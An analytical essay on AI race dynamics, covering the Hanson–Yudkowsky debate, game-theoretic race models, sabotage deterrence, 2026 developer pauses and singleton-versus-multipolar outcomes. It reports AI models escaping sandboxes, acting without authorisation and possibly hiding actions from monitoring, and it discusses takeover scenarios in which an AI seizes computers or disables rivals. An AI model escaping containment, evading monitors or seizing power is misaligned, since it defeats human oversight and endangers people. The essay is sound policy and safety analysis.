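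Yudkowsky was closer on some other questions. Hanson expected engineers to copy the human brain in software before anyone wrote a comparable AI, and in 2019 he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Both predictions look much less plausible now. But Hanson could be wrong about what AI would be like and when it would arrive, and still be right that the leaders would stay close together.

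A close race at this stage is only moderate evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Suppose a close race was 90% likely if Hanson was right and 50% likely if Yudkowsky was. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally probable should now give Hanson's a 64% chance and Yudkowsky's 36%.

The stage that worried Yudkowsky most begins when AI systems do most of the research. People did most of the research behind the models in these rankings, and those people read each other's papers and changed jobs. If a lab's own AI produced 90% of its progress and 10% came from outside, making that AI 50% more productive would speed the lab up by 45%, compared with 5% in the earlier example. A seven-week lead would also matter more if progress were faster.

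## Rivalry over resources and races between developers

How a lead affects a competition depends partly on how trailing competitors expect the leader to behave. If they think it will use its advantage to take everything, they have little reason to share research with it, buy from it or wait for their own safety tests to finish. In "Total Tech Wars", posted on 29 November 2008, Hanson warned that such expectations can cause the conflict they predict.

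The post replied to Yudkowsky and the researcher Carl Shulman. Yudkowsky had just described a race in which a single day's lead in copying human brains in software might be decisive. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood such a race would let a private firm win it. He added that anyone able to keep software workers obedient could also use them to set up a singleton.

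Hanson noted that every new technology benefits some people more than others and leaves a few worse off. Anyone can therefore describe it as a conflict, and people can treat any conflict as a total war, in which the enemy will accept nothing but complete victory. A side that believes this will share nothing, tolerate little dissent at home and put all its resources into growing or fighting. Its opponents may then have to do the same, even reluctantly. Such a war may involve no shooting for years, because the best plan may be to grow quietly and convert the gains into weapons at the end.

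Hanson accepted that brain emulation could make one group very rich if that group made the last breakthrough when computers were already cheap. But every big technology lets someone gain a lot, so he thought people should explain what makes a particular one different before they treat it as a war. He also thought people were biased towards seeing races. Governments had wasted a lot of money on races that their region supposedly had to win, and they tended to exaggerate the benefits of being first and the harm of letting someone else dominate.

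Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner-take-all", since a winner could take everything without fighting. Hanson answered that the change of name made little difference, since it hardly matters to the losers whether the winner shoots them or starves them. Yudkowsky also distinguished three kinds of technology. If progress is smooth enough, nobody takes everything, even when developers keep secrets. If it is somewhat steeper, a leader can dominate through compound growth when developers keep secrets, but not when they share. If it includes sudden cliffs, one developer will eventually make a discovery that lets it take over, however much they all shared before. He thought prophecies could be self-fulfilling only in the second case, where he put nanotechnology. He put AI in the third.

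Some made-up payoffs for a developer deciding whether to share show why a cliff matters:

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shares | 10 | 2 |
| Developer keeps secrets | 8 | 4 |

This developer should share if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to share, and otherwise keep secrets. If the rival faces the same payoffs, the two can end up with 10 each or 4 each from the same technology, depending on what they believe about each other. Hanson's warning applies fully here. But if a cliff raises the payoff for keeping secrets from a rival that shares from 8 to 15, keeping secrets is better whatever the rival does, so reassurance alone can't prevent the race.

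One of Hanson's readers made much the same objection. An actor with a brief but overwhelming advantage might conclude that using it is the best option, whatever anyone else believes, especially if part of the advantage is thinking faster than everyone else. The reader thought no further argument was needed. That goes too far, because someone still has to show that the advantage would be overwhelming, and Hanson told Yudkowsky he hadn't yet seen such an argument. But the objection does show that careful talk can't prevent a war that an actor would have started regardless of what others said.

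### When one side's gain is another's loss

In a comment on Hanson's list of factors, Yudkowsky suggested adding "Rivalness", meaning whether one party's use of a resource keeps others from using it. Many developers can use a good design at once unless a patent stops them. But an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs from using them.

Hanson's "Grab It First" explains why rivalry over resources rewards haste. Suppose a network of computers is worth $100 million and costs $1 million to seize and secure. Getting there first is worth up to $99 million, so each contender has reason to sacrifice a lot for speed, such as a month of safety tests. If better security raises the cost of seizure to $90 million, the reward for haste falls to $10 million. Similarly, if the owner charges nearly $100 million for the use of the network, the first customer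 gains little by arriving early. Ordinary computer security and prices can therefore slow a race without any agreement between the contenders.

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that a seizure of computers could matter even more than one would expect from their value, because the extra computing power might push a slowly improving AI past the point where its improvements sustain themselves. He thought that renting a large amount of computing power might do the same.

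Whether countries are rivals over AI depends on whether they care about their income or their relative power. Growth makes many conflicts less bitter, because everybody can end up with more. Suppose two countries each produce 50 units of output, and AI raises the total to 300, of which the leader gets 210 and the follower 90. People in the follower country are 80% richer than before, but the leader's economy is now more than twice as large as theirs. If military strength depends on output, they are also much less secure.

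Hanson emphasized that most conflicts in modern society take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending what they have won. He hoped that firms working on brain emulation would likewise pursue profits and depend on one another. Most later writers on AI races worried more about governments, because two nuclear-armed states can't rely on courts and police to keep their rivalry within limits, as two companies in one country usually can.

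### The nuclear comparison

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong compared a race to an intelligence explosion with the race to build nuclear weapons. They worried that an intelligence explosion could speed up research so much that a lag of a few months would become a gap of many technological generations. They thought a gap that large was much more likely than a one-generation gap to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival. They didn't expect military robots alone to upset the balance of power, because a country with slightly worse drones could still deter attack with its nuclear missiles.

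The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. These tests were years apart even though spies had helped the Soviet Union and Britain had taken part in the American project. Preserving the monopoly that the United States held from 1945 to 1949 would have required a great deal of money and killed many people. Shulman and Armstrong thought a country with a similar lead in AI might keep its monopoly with much less expense and loss of life.

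The risk of accidents was also different for the atomic bomb than for AI. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, considered whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but calculated that this was extremely improbable. So we can learn little from the history of the bomb about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a large risk of global disaster. The winner of a race to build AI would get most of the benefits, while an accident would threaten everyone. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or reckless countries to take the lead. Such a country might, for example, give an AI more computing power, which would speed up its work but leave people less able to supervise it.

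They concluded that countries had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to agree on. A bomb requires rare materials and large, recognizable equipment, whereas they thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines all over a country. A country that secretly broke the treaty might also become too powerful to punish.

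Inspection looks somewhat easier now, because developers train the leading models in data centers that use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can show buildings of that size, but not whether a developer has learned to train the same model with a tenth of the chips.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first true AI. The model also covers races between companies, because its competitors are simply "teams". Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

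The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know:

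- If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the winner chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

Whenever a formula gives a number above 1, the team chooses complete safety. The last formula follows from the runner-up's options. To win, the runner-up must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's, so its success would be worth at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stops trying to overtake when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e.

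Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, μ is 2, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. If neither team knows its position, both choose complete safety, and the stronger team wins without any risk of disaster. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, so the stronger team still wins but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose and is willing to abandon safety entirely. The stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

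Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster, with μ still at 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely or leaves the risk unchanged, and the same is usually true of more teams. Disaster is also more likely when teams know their own capability, or everyone's, than when they know none. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but with two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ of only 0.5, disaster is less likely when all capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). More teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the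 risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

This creates a problem for Hanson's advice to keep competitors close together. If the teams know each other's capabilities and their enmity doesn't change, halving the leader's lead also halves its safety. But some of the measures Hanson recommended, such as owning shares in each other, would also reduce enmity, and halving both the lead and the enmity leaves the winner's safety the same.

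The model probably overstates how reckless bitter rivals would be, since a team with maximum enmity is indifferent between a rival's success and a disaster that might kill its own members. Armstrong and colleagues excluded teams that would prefer the disaster. The model's safest case, in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, is also hard to reproduce now that public tests rank new AI models within days of their release. Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust, and steering research towards methods in which skimping on safety gives less of an advantage.

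### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

People often assume that a large enough danger would make everyone slow down. David Tan, a finance researcher, disputes this. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries deciding whether to be the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do. Their payoffs are:

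Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of the AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is each country's loss in a disaster, I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the value. A country deploys first if leading is better than following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same on both lines, so it cancels out.

Suppose the AGI is worth $3 trillion, costs $1 trillion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe. Suppose also that a disaster would cost each country $20 trillion and that the follower gets no share of the AGI's value. The leader can expect to lose $2.6 trillion and the follower $4 trillion, so each country would rather lead. If a disaster would cost each country $100 trillion, the expected losses rise to $18.6 trillion and $20 trillion, but the leader's is still $1.4 trillion smaller.

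Tan calls the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, leading beats following once the AGI is worth $1.25 trillion, but deployment only breaks even at $6.25 trillion. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the disaster costs $100 trillion, the break-even point rises to $26.25 trillion, while leading still beats following from $1.25 trillion.

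Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the less attractive attacking becomes, because waiting doesn't get any worse.

The danger does affect the decision if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80% and its rival's at 75%, and a disaster would cost $20 trillion. By its own estimate, deploying before its rival reduces the expected loss by $1 trillion, as much as the whole investment. It would then be willing to deploy first even if the AGI had no commercial value. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who can't all be right that they are the safest. In the same model, a developer that thought its rival was more careful would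 have a reason to wait.

Tan suggests making developers liable for disasters or making winners share the prize. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower gets about 44% of the AGI's value. Liability is a less convincing remedy for a disaster so severe that no courts would be left to enforce it. Tan argues it would still deter developers, because they couldn't know in advance whether a failure would be small enough to leave someone able to sue them.

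### A case for pausing out of self-interest

Other economists and philosophers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Tan, cooperation can be stable in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar case for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly all economically valuable mental work.

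In their model, two countries each choose to race, with a 15% chance of disaster if they win, or to pause, which removes that chance but slows them down. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures how much winning matters. A disaster costs each country C, which can be far more than 1. A country should pause if C is at least:

- (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1, if its rival pauses
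- (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1, if its rival races

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B is 0.15/σ, where σ measures how uncertain the technology is. When σ is small, racing against a country that has paused gives a large advantage.

Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Under the formulas, both countries race if a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each country wants to do what the other does, so the result depends on trust. Doubling σ lowers the upper threshold to about 2.2, because racing then improves a country's chances less.

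A gap between the countries can make the outcome worse. If C is 3 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. The follower should race, because it could overtake a cautious leader. At the same C, evenly matched countries could keep to a mutual pause.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a country holds back. In Tan's model, its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed, but Tan leaves this option out because he is describing the end of a race already under way. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that holds back may still win safely, and if both pause, there is no danger. A large C can change the countries' behavior in this model because their choices affect how likely the disaster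 is.

Both results follow from their assumptions, and they may describe different stages of one race. Countries that are years from superintelligence can hold off on building it for now. A country that believes its rival will deploy next week is closer to Tan's situation. This is a reason to negotiate early, but it also raises doubts about whether a moratorium would last. Roussel and colleagues let each country choose only once, so their model can't be used to tell whether a country would break the agreement when it had nearly built superintelligence. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and some of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

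Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But the C in their formulas is the cost as governments see it, and a president may worry more about a rival country than voters do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and no country could verify that the others had stopped. They also reject an American project to monopolize superintelligence, because China would detect it by satellite and act before it succeeded. They expect countries to use force, or the threat of it, to stop each other from gaining such a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear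 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A country that fears a rival's AI project could begin by spying on it. It could then secretly corrupt the project's training data, launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power supply, or, in an extreme case, bomb the data center. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the project's owner couldn't prevent all of this. No country can yet protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. Any rival that found a project intolerable could therefore disable it, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues think countries are already close to a standoff.

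In Tan's terms, sabotage gives the follower an option besides deploying first or accepting whatever the leader deploys, so the harm from a disaster no longer cancels out when the follower compares its options. Greater danger gives the follower more reason to intervene and the leader more reason to stop before that happens.

One important weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that everybody recognizes a nuclear attack, but an AI project may become dangerous through a software change that outsiders can't see. The same data center may also serve ordinary customers at some times and train a threatening model at others. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to publish which actions would bring which response, allow inspections and build data centers away from cities. Yet they also favor secret attacks that look like ordinary technical faults. A developer that blames bad luck for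 a failed training run won't learn that it has crossed a line, so such an attack may delay the project without deterring anyone. But countries that prepare more openly to sabotage each other also run a greater risk of the self-fulfilling war that Hanson described.

### What developers and governments did in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is broadly consistent with the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities takes more precautions when it is further ahead.

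Two developers paused some of their work that summer, which was harder to reconcile with the most pessimistic models of AI races. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused work on its most advanced models and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic wrote that month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

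OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its new offline environments. The models found several, including routes to the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses.

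A model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so OpenAI could probably pause for 11 days without falling far behind. The company also had its own reasons to be careful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents. Angry customers and lawsuits would hurt OpenAI much more than its competitors. The danger therefore doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model, where a disaster hurts everyone equally.

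Tan predicted that smaller disasters would not deter developers as long as the winner could still take everything. The pauses are some evidence against this, since the incidents did make companies stop. But OpenAI stopped training for less than two weeks in September, and no company faced a situation where pausing meant letting a rival deploy AGI first, so it is still unknown what they would do in that position.

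Outsiders also have trouble judging what a pause achieved. In October, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research said that a trial review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs. A competitor considering its own pause would have had to rely on OpenAI's account of them.

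Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a partial solution in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment. In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals increases risk because a developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Evaluators would instead report whether the rival is cutting corners, and learning that it isn't would give the developer a reason to be careful too.

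On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If auditors publish what they find, developers might trust each other more, but the accord does little to change what a company gains by violating it.

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to slow down AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

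The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent had broken into its infrastructure by accident. This matters especially if countries are ready to sabotage each other's projects, because the victim may be unable to tell an escaped agent from a deliberate attack. A message through the channel could at least give the victim a reason to investigate before retaliating.

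Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and President Xi planned to discuss the channel on 18 and 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted each to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. On the eve of the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

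## Whether one winner or many ends better

People who model AI races usually count a rival's victory as a loss, without asking whether the world is worse off with one winner than with several. Yudkowsky addressed that question in "Singletons Rule OK", a post defending the idea of a single power at the top of the world. He published it on 30 November 2008, the day after Hanson's warning about total war.

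### A single power that leaves people alone

Yudkowsky described a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give somebody the option of becoming a singleton. What they do with the option depends on their values. An AI that cared only about making paper clips would take everything, including the atoms in our bodies, because it could make far more paper clips that way than by sharing. But he said a friendly mind could have the same option and leave people alone.

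He thought a world without a singleton would be worse. Agents that can all physically attack one another have to spend a huge part of their resources on defense and deterrence. If nobody enforces property rights in space, they will also race to claim it, and those that put everything into sending out more ships will crowd out those that stop to enjoy life. As Bostrom had noted, Hanson himself had built a model in 1998 that predicted such a race unless a singleton prevented it.

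Yudkowsky also pointed out that any world that successfully bans slavery must be able to stop people from doing certain things with their computers. He imagined a serial killer's descendant who owns all the computers around a star, runs captive minds on them, and has enough weapons to keep rescuers away.

Yudkowsky hoped that if no mind could improve itself fast enough to take over, software copies of people would set up a central constitution under majority control. He asked Hanson what he would do if a single winner, or singleton, were unavoidable. Hanson said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. He agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one. To him, announcing that your AI will take over the world sounded like declaring war on everybody else. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with the world every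 time he shopped at a supermarket.

### Fear of absolute power

One reader of the post was terrified of any government with absolute power. The reader argued that if a group controlled the singleton, its members would fight over control of the group, and that a democracy could still vote for a disaster. Whoever wrote the first constitution might also take the chance to be king, which George Washington had turned down. The reader preferred rival powers, even if that meant many casualties, because there would at least be periods when nobody ruled everyone, whereas a tyrant who captured a singleton might never lose it.

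Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's remark about power corrupting applies to humans. He thought building an AI without the human weakness for power would be easier than giving it good values or trusting the people who set it up. Another reader agreed and argued that competition has turned out well partly because the competitors were people with families, friends and reputations. If so, we can learn little from its record about competition among machines that have none of these.

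This answer covers only power that the AI holds for itself. If a company trains an AI to obey its chief executive, the chief executive is the singleton, and Acton's remark applies again. Developers also train today's models on human writing, so a model might pick up some human habits nobody intended.

Readers also disagreed about whether independent powers could police each other. One suggested that a hundred neighbors could aim lasers at the serial killer's star system and threaten to fire unless he stopped. Yudkowsky asked how they would know what he was doing, since torture inside a computer can't be seen from outside. Another reader thought that agents competing for all available resources wouldn't spend any on rescuing strangers. The first reader replied that the neighbors could keep some of the killer's property, and that there might be too few generations for such agents to evolve.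 If the number of settled stars doubles with each generation, 73 generations are enough to reach about 10²² stars. But that counts only journeys between stars, and software could go through many generations at each stop.

One argument for a singleton was that people are unsure what is right, and a singleton that discovers it was a mistake can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can call back a wave of colonizing ships. Bostrom worried mainly that a bad singleton would have no neighbors to limit the damage or provide a better example. A country with ruinous policies may fall behind its neighbors, lose people to emigration, be invaded, or copy a country that is doing better. He suggested that a good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it. Both arguments seem right, but a singleton can correct itself only if it notices the mistake and wants to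 fix it.

### Friendly projects and friendly products

That December, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson separated two dangers that people often discussed together. A project is friendly if the team that wins the race treats the losers well, while a product is friendly if the AI cooperates with its makers rather than rebelling. A team could keep perfect control of its AI and use it to enslave everybody, or sincerely plan to share everything and then lose control.

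Hanson's recommended remedies for unfriendly projects included sharing information and owning shares in each other. He liked the board game Imperial, in which the players are bankers who lend to countries at war. A player whose country is under threat can fight back or buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought such arrangements would fail mainly because of the distrust that makes all human cooperation difficult.

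Hanson thought unfriendly products would come mainly from poor judgment, since most teams have good reason not to build something that turns on them. Teams might still take too much risk if they kept most of the gains while a disaster would hurt everyone, which he saw as a possible reason for regulation. When Yudkowsky said the product was his main concern, Hanson added that the danger came from the project leaders who most underestimated the problem. If every leader took it seriously, he thought, they would isolate their AIs, test their values and slow down enough to follow what was happening.

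The more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one leader underestimates the danger and goes ahead. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 20%, leaders' estimates are spread around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a leader goes ahead if the estimate is below 10%. A single leader has a 16% chance of going ahead. With ten leaders who judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%, even though each is as careful as the single leader. Hanson suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might give leaders a shared, believable estimate. That would help leaders who are honestly mistaken, but not those who don't care about the risk to others.

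### Ten winners with a 60% chance each

A simple example shows why people who agree about the dangers can disagree about how many winners there should be. Suppose that anyone who wins the AI transition has a 60% chance of having good values. With one winner, there is a 60% chance of an entirely good world and a 40% chance of an entirely bad one. With ten equal and independent winners, good actors will on average control 60% of the resources. Which is better depends on how many of the ten have to be good:

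| What a good outcome requires | One winner | Ten winners |
|---|---|---|
| At least one good winner | 60% | 99.99% |
| Good winners hold more than half the resources | 60% | 63% |
| No bad winner at all | 60% | 0.6% |

The last row applies if any bad actor can and will destroy everything. All ten must then be good, and the chance of that is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

If instead nobody can destroy anything and the value of the world is proportional to the share in good hands, one winner and ten are equally good on average. But results vary more with one winner: the good share has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, compared with 15 for ten. Ten winners are therefore the better choice for someone who thinks a world that is 60% good is nearly as valuable as one that is entirely good. Someone who thinks a single torture chamber ruins the whole world should prefer one winner, because avoiding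 that requires every winner to be good, which is less likely with ten.

The figures in the table also assume that each winner turns out good or bad independently of the others. If all ten winners copied the same design and shared all its flaws, they would be all good or all bad, and every figure would be 60%. That would lower the chance of a good outcome if one good winner is enough, but greatly raise it if a single bad one could kill everyone. AI developers today use similar methods and train on much of the same text, so their failures are unlikely to be fully independent.

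The chance of survival changes quickly with how easy destruction is. If each bad actor has a chance d of destroying everything, ten winners survive with this probability:

(1 − 0.4d)¹⁰

When d is 10%, the result is 66%, slightly better than the 60% for one winner. The two are equal when d is about 12%. A vaccine or a stronger computer network that moves d from 20% to 5% would therefore change which world is safer, without changing anybody's values. (It would raise the chance of survival with ten winners from 43% to 82%.)

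Even this assumes that bad actors get only one chance. If ten winners keep the peace by bargaining and deterrence, and each year there is a 1% chance that this fails and leads to a war that kills everyone, they have a 37% chance of surviving a century. The chance falls below 60% after 51 years, or after about 510 years if the yearly risk is 0.1%. The risk accumulates because the peace has to hold every year, whereas the risk of ending up with a bad single winner is taken only once, at least if the winner's values don't change later.

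### When a lead becomes decisive

A developer can be ahead of its rivals without being able to control them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked when a lead would become a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to take control of the world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for a reading group on the book, summarizes his reasoning. Leading projects in the past were usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff is fast enough, the leader could finish it before a rival begins its own. A rival that begins before the leader finishes might still be far weaker at that point.

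Bostrom also thought an AI would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage to form a singleton. One reader illustrated his point about caution with the example of the United States after it built the atomic bomb. Its leaders probably wouldn't have accepted a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, but an AI that cared about resources in distant galaxies might.

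In a reply for the same reading group, Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread around the world because a small group with better technology still does less research than everyone else combined. A project with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely. The biggest developers now spend far more than $1 billion, so the necessary jump is smaller. By the same reasoning, a project with a budget of $100 billion would need to become only about 100 times as productive.

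Another reader objected that a project could steal what it needed, or would only have to match the world's armies. Christiano answered that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let the company seize theirs. Grace added that an AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity without giving anyone control of the world, if thousands of separate customers controlled its copies.

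The readers also argued about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. One thought it showed what a few hundred men with better technology could do. Others pointed out that European diseases had killed many people and that local rebels had joined the Spanish in large numbers. A later commenter replied that an AI could also find allies, perhaps by advising one side in a human war and ending up in charge afterward. If so, it would be too strict to test whether an AI could defeat all humans by itself.

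The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turned the question into one of timing in "The Polarity Problem". In their basic model, the first powerful AI tries to disable all its rivals permanently, and it succeeds if:

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose the leading AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI, 15 days behind, needs three days to prepare a defense. The defense will be ready on day 18, so the attack fails. If the second AI is seven weeks behind, about the median lead on Epoch AI's index, the defense will be ready on day 52 and the attack succeeds. The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model as long as it is the same for both AIs.

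Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued provisionally that an attack will probably take less time than either the lag or the defense, so a single winner is likely. Part of their evidence comes from computer security. If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. But a defender who spends enough to find all 100 is safe however much the attacker spends. If everyone invested more in security, the advantage could therefore shift to the defense.

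### The case for many AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein considered this likely result, a single winner, more dangerous than the survival of many AIs. They asked readers to suppose that only 10% of powerful AIs have values in line with ours. If one AI defeats the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares our values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on our side. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small countries do in international politics.

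If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being on our side, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten is, and with 100 it is nearly certain. But this protects us only if a minority of friendly AIs is enough. If a majority were needed, humanity's chance would be only about 0.015% with ten AIs, compared with 10% with one. Small countries can join coalitions partly because they have soldiers, ports or votes that larger ones want. It isn't clear what people could offer AIs that do everything better, unless we keep legal control of something valuable, such as land, power stations or the chips the AIs run on.

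Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledged a second problem, which is that even if many AIs were friendly, people could die as bystanders in a long war between them. They accepted that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to take a single risk on one AI's values. They still leaned towards many AIs, but called this judgment tentative and told readers who disagreed to reverse the recommendations.

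### What competition does to the survivors

The ten-winner example gives every actor a fixed set of values. Bostrom worried that a world of competing AIs could go badly even if all of them obeyed the law. *Superintelligence 17*, another guide from the reading group, summarizes his argument. If a machine can do a person's job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay the person more than that, even if nobody can live on it. The owners of machines and other capital will receive all the income, which will be enormous, and everyone else will depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, which people stopped needing once they had cars and tractors.

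The economist Tyler Cowen expected machines to keep making some human work more valuable. He thought people who worked well with machines would become very rich and would pay others to be their coaches, companions and servants. The guide responds that once a machine can do everything a person can, the person can hardly earn more than the machine costs to run. Some customers might still pay extra for a human, as they do for live music. As a safer remedy, the guide mentions giving everyone a portfolio of shares at 18, with temporary limits on selling it, so that people own part of what replaces them.

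Population growth could undo this. Software can copy itself in minutes, and the AIs or software copies of people that reproduce most will soon make up most of the population. If each newcomer receives a share of common resources, Bostrom argued, the population will grow until everyone has barely enough. Settling space would only delay this, because the volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between year 10 and year 100, that volume would grow 1,000 times at most, while a population that doubles every year would grow about 10²⁷ times. Making parents pay for their offspring could prevent the problem, but only where somebody can enforce the rule.

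A reader of this chapter took Bostrom to mean that a world of many AIs would probably turn out either very good or very bad. In the ten-winner example, having more winners made extreme results less likely because one winner's failure didn't affect the others. But market pressure acts on all of them at once, so ten companies that each start with good values may all have to cut the same corners to stay in business.

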